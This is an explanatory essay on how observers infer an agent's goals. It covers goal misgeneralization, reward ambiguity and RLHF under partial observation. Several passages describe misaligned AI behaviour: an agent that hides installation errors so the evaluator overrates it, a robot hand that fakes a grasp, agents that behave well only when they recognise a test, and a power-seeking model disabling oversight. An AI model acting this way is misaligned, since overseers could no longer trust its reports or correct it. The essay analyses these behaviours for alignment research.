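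Their model therefore gives the agent beliefs that may be false, and lets it discount the future hyperbolically. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a reward that is d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures the agent's impatience. With k = 1, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. But $100 after 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 after 31 days is worth 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

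In one example, a man takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch was closer to where he started, so he probably set out for the café and failed to foresee the temptation. If so, he must value the café more than the doughnuts, or he would not have headed for it, but not much more, or he would have walked past the shop. A man with the same tastes who knew his own weakness would take a longer route that avoids the shop.

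Evans and colleagues asked people to explain these two journeys in their own words, without telling them what the man liked or knew. Thirty-one people saw him end up with doughnuts. Some wrote that he did not know about the nearer branch, some that he liked the second branch better, and some that he gave in to temptation. Forty people saw him take the longer route, which passed a closed noodle shop. One explanation was that he had wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. For both journeys, explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences scored higher than those based on temptation, and the model's ranking was similar. Temptation explains the journeys only if he values the café and the doughnuts almost equally, which makes it less likely from the start.

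In another of their experiments, 120 people knew that the man was well informed and had seen him go to the café twice before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the same routes. So the reason an observer infers can depend on what she already knows.

Another 50 people saw three journeys, two ending at the doughnut shop and one, by the longer route, at the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the man preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought he did. With a margin of error of seven points, this result is compatible with an even split, but it is far from what one would expect if people simply counted choices. The man was not real, so there were no actual preferences to check these answers against, and Evans and colleagues call for standards other than human judgement.

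### When the agent is a trained network

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) points out that the rationality assumption is false even for people. Psychologists have documented systematic errors in human decisions since the 1970s, though human observers share many of these errors and can allow for them. Evans and colleagues could include temptation in their model because psychologists had already described it, but nobody has a similar catalogue of errors for a newly trained network.

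The softmax also treats each error as independent, which describes a trained policy poorly. For example, the CoinRun agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall. If each jump were an independent decision, a hundred of them would be overwhelming evidence that its goal was there. But a network given nearly the same image each time will produce nearly the same output, so the hundred jumps may provide little more evidence than the first few.

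An observer can also only choose among the goals she has thought of. Suppose she gives the CoinRun agent a 99% chance of wanting the coin and a 1% chance of wanting to reach the wall. In a level with the coin in the middle, she sees the agent take three steps past it, each as informative as the steps in the example with A and B. The probability she gives to the wall goal rises from 1% to 80%. If she had never thought of that goal, its prior would be zero, no number of steps would raise it, and she would have to attribute the missed coin to clumsiness.

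In one of Baker and colleagues' models, the agent had a single fixed goal, so a detour could only be an error. This model fitted people's judgements best when the agent was assumed to be very unreliable. Similarly, an observer who considers too few possible goals will mistake goal misgeneralization for incompetence.

### Watching agents learn

Few studies have asked people directly what they infer from watching a reinforcement learning agent. *Can you see how I learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) did so in two experiments. In the first, an interview study, nine people watched videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and said aloud what they thought was happening. Five of the nine knew something about reinforcement learning. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every square.

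Of the 264 statements, 127 fell under four themes. Fifty concerned how the agent made decisions, 36 what it knew, 23 its goals and 18 how it learned. Participants described the agent as remembering, realising and thinking. One inferred that it wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward function contained nothing about safety. The inference had some basis, since an agent that falls into a hole doesn't reach the exit, but it treated a possible means of reaching the exit as a separate goal. The set-up also encouraged participants to describe the agent in human terms, since it appeared on the screen as an elf and one question asked what was going on in its "brain".

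In the second experiment, Hilpert and colleagues replaced the elf with robots and recruited 34 people online. One robot had to clean up dirt without breaking vases and then leave the room, and the other had to push a box of medication across a table. Each participant saw three videos of each robot, from early, middle and late in its training. After every video, they answered an open question on each of the four themes, which gave 816 answers.

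Participants' estimates of how much the robots had learned closely followed the actual learning curves. Participants also readily attributed goals to the robots. The researchers counted 276 mentions of goals about the task's outcome and 55 of goals such as speed, accuracy or safety, but only four statements that a robot had no goal. Ninety statements described a robot as choosing by expected outcomes, for example by calculating the right path to the dirt, while 49 described its choices as random or exploratory.

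These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because participants had read what each robot was supposed to do and what it was rewarded for before they watched the videos. Many of the 276 mentions may simply repeat that briefing. The question "What goals do you think the robot has?" also presupposes that it has some. Hilpert and colleagues did not compare the answers with what the robots' choices depended on, and they recommend that future studies check whether different coders sort the statements in the same way. The experiment does show that people can judge quite accurately how well an agent is doing, but it leaves open whether they can also tell why the agent acts as it does.

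### How the supposed reason changes approval

An inferred reason can change how much people approve of an action. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which two-year-olds saw one puppet make a toy play music on its first try, while another needed several tries. At first, the children judged the skilful puppet to be nicer. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The children still wanted to play with the skilful puppet, but now judged the clumsy one to be nicer. Helping would have been easy for the skilful puppet, so its refusal suggested that it did not care.

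*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to social goals. Its model infers from an agent's movements whether that agent is trying to help or hinder another, for instance when the other is trying to climb a hill.

In *Moral character evaluation*, Critcher, Helzer and Tannenbaum (2020) studied the thoughts that adults believe led someone to a decision. They compare judging a person's character to checking a car. A sudden stop shows that the brakes work only if someone pressed the pedal. Similarly, a good deed is a sign of good character only if a suitable thought led to it.

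In the first four studies, participants read about someone facing a moral dilemma, such as whether to kill one person to save five. They rated how likely certain thoughts were to be on that person's mind, for example that killing is wrong or that more people would live. They then learned the person's decision, which the researchers varied at random, and judged the person's character. Because participants gave their ratings before learning the decision, they could not have made up the thoughts to explain it.

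Critcher and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the thoughts people attribute to an agent could affect how they judge him. Any moral thought might count in his favour, whatever he then does. A thought that supports the action he chose might earn him more praise, or one that supports the action he rejected might earn him more blame for ignoring it. They found that people rely on attributed thoughts even when no question draws attention to them, and that circumstances with no moral significance, such as having to decide quickly, affect which thoughts people attribute.

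These studies concern puppets and people, and approving a video game clip may work differently. Some evidence about training agents comes from experiments by Mark Ho and others, summarised by Hilpert and colleagues, in which people taught agents by giving rewards. The teachers used rewards to communicate, and seemed to compare the policy they thought the agent was following with the one they wanted. They kept doing this even when it hindered the agent's learning. A teacher might give an agent a point for each step towards a door, to signal that the step was right, and take nothing away when it steps back. An algorithm that only maximises total points would then learn to walk back and forth.

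## When the behaviour fits more than one reason

An observer who has thought of all the right goals may still be unable to choose between them, however long she watches. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.7 that a CoinRun agent wants the coin and 0.3 that it wants to reach the end wall. She then watches a hundred runs on ordinary levels, where the coin lies at the wall. Both goals lead to the same behaviour on these levels, so each run is equally probable under either. Each run multiplies her odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio. That ratio is 1, so after a hundred runs she still gives the coin a probability of 0.7.

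In the next level the coin lies in the middle, and the agent runs past it. Suppose an agent that wants the coin would do this with probability 0.05, and one that wants the wall with probability 0.95. Her belief in the coin falls to

(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.11

She has therefore learned more from one run in a distinguishing situation than from the hundred before it. A ratio of exactly 1 is an idealisation, since an agent that wants the coin might approach the wall at a slightly different height. If each ordinary run favoured the coin by a ratio of 1.01, a hundred independent runs would raise her belief from 0.7 to 0.86. But a network behaves similarly on similar pictures, so the runs would not be independent and she would learn less.

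### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the reward functions that fit a given optimal policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A university lecture by Oh, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal if, for every state s and every action a,

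Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Each sum is over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the agent's expected return from s′ if it follows π. In words, the action the agent takes must lead to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would lead to.

If every state has the same reward, every state also has the same value, so any policy is optimal. In the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Martin adds that a reward function R and its multiple 5R explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin. This rule excludes the constant reward, but it adds no evidence for the reward it selects. On ordinary CoinRun levels, a reward for the coin would tie with an equal reward for the wall.

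Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much about a reward function several kinds of data leave undetermined, even in infinite amounts. Potential shaping is one change to the reward function that such data often cannot reveal. It attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. Over a run of n steps, the discounted additions sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of 0, all runs from the same starting state change by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. A reward function can thus give points for every step towards a door, and take them back when the agent retreats, without making the agent value the approach itself. It would therefore be a mistake to read such a reward function as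 a list of the agent's reasons.

The table gives the main results of Skalse and colleagues. A transition is one step from a state to the next.

| What the observer knows exactly | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| How often a softmax agent takes each action | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action |
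| How often a Bradley–Terry evaluator prefers each possible segment to each other | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| The same, but only for complete runs from the start | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states, and rewards for transitions that no run can reach |
| Which segment an error-free evaluator prefers | Rewards for impossible transitions and the scale of the rest; in some environments, everything about the rest but their order and which are zero |

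An evaluator who makes mistakes can reveal more about how much they value each outcome than one who makes none. Suppose each run ends after one step with one of three prizes, worth 0, 1 and 3 to the evaluator. An error-free evaluator would rank the prizes in the same order if they were worth 0, 1 and 1.5. But suppose the agent can choose between the middle prize and an even chance of the best or the worst. It should gamble in the first case, where the gamble is worth 1.5, but not in the second, where it is worth 0.75. An evaluator who errs as the Bradley–Terry model assumes would choose the best prize over the middle one 88% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the errors.

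The third row is consistent with the earlier example, in which labels from ordinary levels could not separate a coin reward from a wall reward. Touching a coin in the middle is an impossible transition in those levels, so the labels leave its reward open. This does no harm as long as the agent stays on ordinary levels, where either reward leads to the same policy. In general, ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result in the intended use.

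This ambiguity can become harmful after a small change in the environment. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. One reward function gives 0 for either state, and another gives 10 for the first and −10 for the second. The action is worth 0 on average under both, so demonstrations by an agent that maximises expected return cannot distinguish the two functions. If the first state comes up 90% of the time in the new environment, the action is worth 0 under one function and 8 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a reward function that fits such demonstrations could give an action any average reward. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state. Comparisons of segments avoid this problem because the evaluator sees which state followed.

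Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that an observer can resolve it for agents with entropy regularisation, which gain something by keeping their choices partly random. The observer must see the same reward pursued in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. All of these results assume that the behaviour or the labels follow a given model, which is rarely quite true of people.

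### Goals and planning errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer if she does not know how well the agent plans. They describe the agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer has to work out both R and p from the policy alone, π = p(R). To make her task as easy as possible, they assume she knows the policy perfectly in every state.

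Even so, any reward function fits any policy π, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward. If a planner and a reward function fit the policy, so do the negated reward function and a planner that minimises reward wherever the original maximises it. For example, a competent agent that wants the coin behaves exactly like an agent that hates coins and always acts against its own interests. Observing the agent in more environments does not help, because the observer already knows what it would do in all of them.

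The opening example avoided this problem by assuming that an agent that wants the coin passes it with probability 0.05. An observer who believed that the agent does the reverse of what it wants would swap 0.05 and 0.95. After the same run, her belief that the agent wants the coin would rise from 0.7 to 0.98. Nobody would make her assumption about a CoinRun agent, but the run does not refute it. A distinguishing situation separates two goals only if the observer assumes something about the agent's competence.

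Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some empty explanations are never much more complex than the simplest one that fits, so preferring simple explanations does little to rule them out. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A program that produces any fitting pair of planner and reward function can apply the planner to the reward function to obtain the policy. With a few more instructions, it can then build an empty explanation, such as a planner that ignores rewards together with a reward of zero everywhere, or a planner that takes the highest immediate reward together with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. Reversing the signs also takes only a few instructions. The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations are short.

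They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much longer than the empty ones. A reasonable account of a person would have to specify, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what she will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and one person may change her mind about them after hearing an argument.

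If this conjecture were false and the reasonable explanation were the shortest, simplicity might favour it after all, even if its rivals were only a few instructions longer. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each additional bit of program, so one that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. Even without the conjecture, behaviour alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right. Yet people often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about rationality and likely goals that they did not learn from observation.

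### What training selects

An engineer who knows how a network was trained can still be unsure why it acts as it does, because training rewards behaviour, and different motivations can produce the same behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes training as selecting the patterns in a network that lead to highly rewarded actions. Suppose a coding model can earn reward by writing the expected test answers straight into its program. It might do so because it seeks reward, because it seeks long-term power and must score well to be deployed, or because it has acquired a collection of habits that happened to be rewarded. If this behaviour earns the most reward, all three motivations lead to it during training. After deployment they can lead to very different actions. For example, the power-seeking model might disable its oversight.

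As with the hundred ordinary runs, if selection multiplies each motivation's share by a factor that depends only on the reward it earns, two motivations that earn the same reward keep their original ratio. The result then depends on which motivations were likely before this training began. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one account of this starting point for language models. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters from its first training on text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them. The Alignment Forum post cautions that the selection argument leaves out how an AI might change its motivations by reflecting on them, which could be the most important cause.

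Real training also adjusts one network step by step rather than choosing among finished candidates, and some features are easier to learn than others. Brown and Young measured the effects in small mazes. They trained agents to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. The reward was the same whether an agent went for red things, for crosses or only for red crosses. They then trained some agents again with another object. Brown and Young tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, including a colour and shapes that no agent had been trained to seek.

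The agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object an Elo-style score, and for 89.73% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Agents kept their goals from the first round through the second, even if the second object lacked the relevant features. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have.

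Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the object's value to a fixed level, say 5, and divides the increase among its features in proportion to the square of how noticeable each one is. If shape is twice as noticeable as colour, training on a red cross gives "cross" 4 points and "red" 1. A blue cross is then worth 4 and a red ring 1, so the agent chooses the blue cross about 20 times as often as the red ring. If the agent next trains on blue crosses, their value can rise by only 1 point, which adds 0.8 to "cross" and 0.2 to "blue". "Red" is still worth 1, so the agent prefers a red ring to a blue one even though it was last trained on blue crosses.

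The full model has 57 adjustable numbers for 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one round of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the rounds did almost as well, so the full model may not yet capture the effects of order correctly. The study used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with one training run per sequence of goals. The preference for shape over colour is a known tendency of such image-processing networks and may not hold for other kinds of network.

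### Searching for distinguishing situations

If the observer has a list of possible goals, she can calculate in advance which situation would reduce her uncertainty most. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If she gives two goals probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, she starts with 0.88 bits. Another ordinary level would remove none of this uncertainty. A level with the coin in the middle would remove 0.62 bits on average. If the coin were so close to the wall that an agent heading for the wall would touch it by accident half the time, the level would remove only 0.19 bits on average.

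A similar calculation can choose which clips to show an evaluator. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on the same labels and asked evaluators about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This was a crude approximation, and it made the results worse in some tasks. It can also miss useful clips. If all the reward models assign high reward to reaching the wall, their predictions will agree on a clip with a displaced coin, so the method will have no basis for selecting it.

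Minimax-regret training does not need a list of rival goals. Regret is the difference between the best return that any policy could get in a level and the return that the current policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level, V is the expected return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels, whereas minimax-regret training minimises the policy's highest regret on any level. An agent that runs past coins has no regret on ordinary levels but high regret on levels with a displaced coin, so a search for high regret leads to these levels.

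Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works if the search is perfect. Their main theorem assumes the policy can see the whole level, so some policy is best in every level and has no regret. A policy within ε of this ideal has a regret of at most ε in each level, so it loses at most ε on average whatever mix of levels it meets later.

The search algorithm keeps a store of levels. It repeatedly generates new levels, estimates the current policy's regret on them and keeps those with the highest estimates. In between, it trains the policy on stored levels and updates their estimates. ACCEL, a more advanced version, also makes small random changes to stored levels. The usual estimate of regret is the best return achieved so far on a level minus the policy's current average return on it. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculated the best possible return exactly, which is feasible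 in a small maze.

They tested these methods in mazes where the share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%. In one maze, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods produced mice that went for the cheese when only 1% of levels had it elsewhere. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three types of maze at every share above zero. It could also prevent the failure when the original mix had no distinguishing levels, if its random changes could create them.

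Results were worse when the algorithm had to estimate regret in a more complex maze, where mice collected keys to open chests and only the chests gave a reward. Training levels usually had few keys and many chests, so collecting every key was sensible. In the rare levels with many keys and few chests, collecting every key wasted time. The agent rarely got a high return on these levels by chance, so its best return so far was a poor estimate of the highest possible return. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

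### Whether people can supply the reward

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong there. This is a serious problem if the reward comes from a model trained on human labels. In the earlier example, the reward model rewards reaching the wall, so under that model an agent that stops for a displaced coin has high regret and one that runs past it has none. The search would therefore select levels with displaced coins, and training on them would reinforce the wrong goal.

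Someone therefore has to judge the situations in which the possible reasons would lead to different behaviour. This is easy in CoinRun, where Armstrong and colleagues needed only one choice between two images. It is harder if the evaluator doesn't know what a good result looks like or can't see the event that matters. She might also prefer the right clip without making clear which feature she cares about, and her stated reason could then help.

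Rare situations are hard for people to find by watching. If one clip in 100,000 distinguishes between the possible reasons, an evaluator who watches 100,000 random five-second clips will need 139 hours and still have a 37% chance of seeing no such clip. A simulator can search much faster, but only among the situations it can produce.

Other situations are too dangerous to stage. To learn whether an agent behaves well only because it lacks the opportunity to seize power, an observer would have to give it a real opportunity. A simulated opportunity is safer, but an agent that wants to be deployed has a reason to behave well whenever it recognises a test. Suppose the observer assigns a probability of 0.7 to the agent having the intended reason, and an agent with that reason always passes. An agent with the other reason passes only when it recognises the test, which happens 90% of the time. A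 pass then raises the observer's probability only from 0.70 to 0.72. Repeating the test would add little if the agent recognises it by the same signs each time.

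## When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

An evaluator can want the right thing from an agent and still be wrong about what it did. In 2017, researchers used people's comparisons of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to stop between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be holding the ball. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* describes the result as a policy that tricks the evaluators.

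An evaluator who preferred such a clip did so for the intended reason. She wanted the hand to grasp the ball and believed that it had. Her label fit that belief, but the hand had not grasped the ball.

The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues. In a companion post, DeepMind (2017) said an advantage of the method is that people can spot and correct undesired behaviour during training. This works when the behaviour looks wrong, but the robot hand's behaviour looked right, so more labels based on the same camera view would have reinforced it.

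### From what happened to what the evaluator prefers

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical model of this problem. The agent produces a trajectory τ, and the evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a video from one side or a log file. Several trajectories may produce the same observation. Her belief B(τ | o) is the probability she gives each trajectory after seeing o. The return function G gives each trajectory its return by her own standards. Since she doesn't know which trajectory occurred, she judges the observation by its expected return:

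G_obs(o) = Σ B(τ | o) G(τ)

The sum runs over all trajectories. Her choice between two clips then follows the Bradley–Terry model, with these apparent returns in place of the true ones.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 5 and a failed one −3, and the two look alike to the camera. If the evaluator gives success a probability of 0.8, a clip of either has an apparent return of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−3) = 3.4. When she compares this ambiguous clip with one that clearly shows a weak grasp worth 2, she prefers the ambiguous clip with probability 0.80. If she could see that the ambiguous clip showed a failure, that probability would be only 0.007.

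The usual training method assumes that the evaluator saw everything. If a given state always looks the same to her, then with enough labels the method will learn the apparent returns, up to a constant. It then trains the agent to maximise them.

The evaluator's 0.8 may be accurate at first. If 80% of the ambiguous clips early in training show real grasps, 3.4 is the correct average. But a real grasp and a failure get the same reward, so training gives the agent no reason to grasp the ball when stopping in front of it is easier. As failures become more common, the true average falls towards −3, while an evaluator who keeps her old belief keeps giving the clips 3.4. Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would get the average right even without watching, but they consider this case unrealistic.

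### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A trajectory's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, and its underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return falls short. In the example, the evaluator overestimates a failure by 6.4 and underestimates a success by 1.6. Averaging each error over the trajectories a policy produces gives the policy's average overestimation and underestimation errors.

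Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two faults, each relative to a reference policy, which here is the truly best policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and apparent return are both higher than the reference policy's, so it looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more. A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and true return are both lower than the reference policy's, meaning that the evaluator underrates it less but it performs worse.

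The paper's example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets her adviser for an hour a week. She could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the time to plan the next steps. If she spends the whole hour on last week's work, her adviser learns more about what she did, but that leaves no time to plan.

Neither definition depends on the agent's reason for acting. The robot hand may have learned to stop at a certain place in the picture without any tendency to try to create false beliefs. An observer could adapt Ward and colleagues' test to find out whether the hand stopped there to mislead the evaluator. She would ensure that the evaluator would believe the hand had grasped the object whatever the hand did, and see whether it then acted differently.

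The main theorem assumes that training finds a policy with the highest possible apparent return, and that each state always looks the same to the evaluator, although different states may look alike. If the trained policy is not truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy does not have the highest apparent return, then the trained policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to that optimal policy.

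Simple arithmetic shows why. A policy's apparent return equals its true return plus its average overestimation minus its average underestimation:

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

The trained policy has a higher apparent return but a lower true return than the optimal one. E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be larger for the trained policy, so either its overestimation (E⁺) is higher or its underestimation (E⁻) is lower. Higher overestimation with the higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation with the lower true return is overjustification.

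The policy that looks best may also be the best, so the theorem doesn't imply that a partial view always causes harm. The evaluator's errors alone also aren't enough to tell whether a policy is good. Lang and colleagues construct an optimal policy that is worse than it looks, and a suboptimal one that is better than it looks. The two faults can also involve events that the agent doesn't control. In another of their examples, training produces a policy that hides bad luck and gives up reward to reveal good luck. The same analysis applies to direct preference optimization, which trains on preference labels without a separate reward model.

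### Hidden errors and unwanted reports

Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only a log file. In the first example, the agent installs drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on the card. The reward is 1 for the drivers, 10 for a working CUDA installation and −5 for a failed one. The agent can also suppress error messages while installing CUDA. Hiding a failure lowers the reward by another point, because the evaluator dislikes the agent concealing errors.

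If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. In the table's first setting, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and in this case she gives a hidden failure a probability of 0.5. In the second, the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the probability rises to 0.9.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return, first setting | Apparent return, first setting | True return, second setting | Apparent return, second setting |
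|---|---|---|---|---|
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the first setting, hiding errors looks best to the evaluator, so the agent learns to do it, a behavior called deceptive inflation. Logging errors would look better only if the evaluator thought the probability of a hidden failure was above 5/6.

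In the second setting, the agent should stop, because CUDA will probably fail. But the evaluator is so suspicious of silent logs that it judges stopping very harshly, and the agent learns to try anyway and leave its errors visible. This is overjustification. Changing the evaluator's level of suspicion would not make stopping look best, because an agent that hides its errors leaves the same silent log when it fails and occasionally produces a visible success.

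In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A working NumPy adds 5 points and a failure subtracts 1. By default, the log records only failures. The agent can request a detailed log that also confirms success, but the evaluator dislikes reading the confirmation, so it subtracts 1 point. If NumPy installs successfully half the time, an attempt gains 2 points on average with the default log and 1.5 with the detailed log.

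An evaluator who believes that silence means success with probability 0.9 gives an agent that skips NumPy 4.5 undeserved points, so skipping looks best. If that probability is 0.1, skipping earns only 0.5 undeserved points and the detailed log looks best. Again, no level of trust leads the agent to choose the quiet attempt, because it looks the same as skipping when it succeeds and worse when it fails.

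To check these calculations, Lang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator and computed the best policy for each. They used both examples with two levels of trust, giving four settings, and repeated each training run ten times. The ordinary method missed the truly best policy in all four settings. When the algorithm took the evaluator's belief into account, it found that policy in three. They also varied the evaluator's trust and the penalties for hidden errors and detailed logs. The ordinary method's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and with four exceptions in the NumPy example.

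The simulated evaluator followed the model's assumptions by design, so these experiments confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about how people read logs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites evidence from less artificial tasks. In experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024), people with limited time or competence overrated the answers and programs of language models trained on human feedback. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2024), a simulated overseer could not tell whether an agent had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the agent learned to go to the ghost.

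### What labels reveal when the evaluator's view is known

The ordinary method goes wrong partly because it treats the evaluator's preference as a judgement of the actual trajectory, rather than of what she believes happened. An algorithm with an accurate model of how she forms her beliefs can interpret her labels correctly, but the labels may still not be enough to determine her return function.

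In the example of the robot hand, suppose the algorithm knows that the evaluator gives success a probability of 0.8. Her labels show that the ambiguous clip is worth 3.4 more than a clip in which the hand does nothing, which is worth 0. The returns must therefore satisfy

0.8 × success + 0.2 × failure = 3.4

Returns of 5 for success and −3 for failure satisfy this equation, but so do 0 for success and 17 for failure, which would make failure the goal. No number of labels on such clips can determine which pair is correct. If the evaluator also judges clips in which a grasp is clearly visible, her labels fix the return for success at 5. The equation then gives −3 for failure, even though she has never knowingly seen a failure.

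Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Even with unlimited labels and a perfect model of the evaluator's belief, the algorithm can't rule out a return function that equals the true one plus a constant and a function G′, if G′ meets two conditions. First, its expected value under the evaluator's belief must be zero for every observation. Second, some assignment of rewards to individual states must produce it. They call the set of such functions the ambiguity and write it as ker B ∩ im Γ, where ker B contains the functions that meet the first condition and im Γ those that meet the second. If the set contains only the zero function, the labels determine the return function up to a constant. Unlike potential shaping, which is harmless when the evaluator sees everything, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

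Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether error messages are on or off, and its true reward is 10 in both cases. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, her labels determine only the average of the two rewards. Rewards of 0 for success with error messages on and 20 for success with them off would fit her labels equally well. If the installation has an even chance of success, the expected return would then be −1.5 with error messages on and 8 with them off, so the agent would learn to hide errors. This explains the one setting in which modelling the evaluator's belief didn't help. The theory predicts the same ambiguity in the other CUDA setting, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck.

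In the NumPy example, the labels determine the return function. Only a quiet success and skipping NumPy look alike. Since a trajectory's return is the sum of the rewards of its states, the algorithm can work out the return of skipping from three trajectories that the log identifies clearly:

skipping NumPy = (Python, then NumPy fails) + (nothing installed) − (NumPy fails at once)

If Python is worth 1, the three returns on the right are 0, 0 and −1, so skipping NumPy is worth 1. Suppose the evaluator believes with probability 0.9 that a silent log means success, and her labels give the silent log an apparent return of 5.5. The return of a quiet success is then (5.5 − 0.1 × 1)/0.9 = 6, which is correct.

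In practice, nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the return function. When there is ambiguity, correcting for her beliefs can do harm, because some return functions that fit her labels lead to worse policies than the ordinary method does. They suggest giving the evaluator a full view in some evaluations, or letting her question the agent about what she cannot see, though questioning helps only if the agent's answers are reliable.

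### Modelling what the evaluator thinks the agent did

A person who watches a robot does not assign probabilities to every possible sequence of states. Lang and Forré therefore describe her beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Their belief model has four parts: a set of features, the strength of each feature in each trajectory, the strength the evaluator believes it has when she sees a given observation, and the values she might attach to the features. If λᵢ(τ) is the actual strength of feature i, εᵢ(o) the strength she believes it has and rᵢ its value to her, then

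true return = Σ λᵢ(τ) rᵢ

evaluator's judgement = Σ εᵢ(o) rᵢ

The algorithm is given the strengths and must infer the values. When the evaluator praises a clip in which the hand stops in front of the ball without grasping it, the belief model records that she thought she saw a grasp. The algorithm can then infer that she values grasping and reward only real grasps.

Features also cover cases where the evaluator sees everything but doesn't understand it. In Lang and Forré's example, a person judges computer programs by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One program is valid but contains a vulnerability that she misses. If she never notices vulnerabilities, her judgements contain no information about how much she dislikes them. A return function that rewards vulnerabilities would then fit her feedback as well as the true one.

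Now suppose she notices the vulnerability in another valid program and rates that program −3, while she rates the program with the missed vulnerability 2. If the programs are otherwise alike, the algorithm can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5 to her and correct the second rating from 2 to −3. This works only if she notices some vulnerabilities and the algorithm knows which ones she missed.

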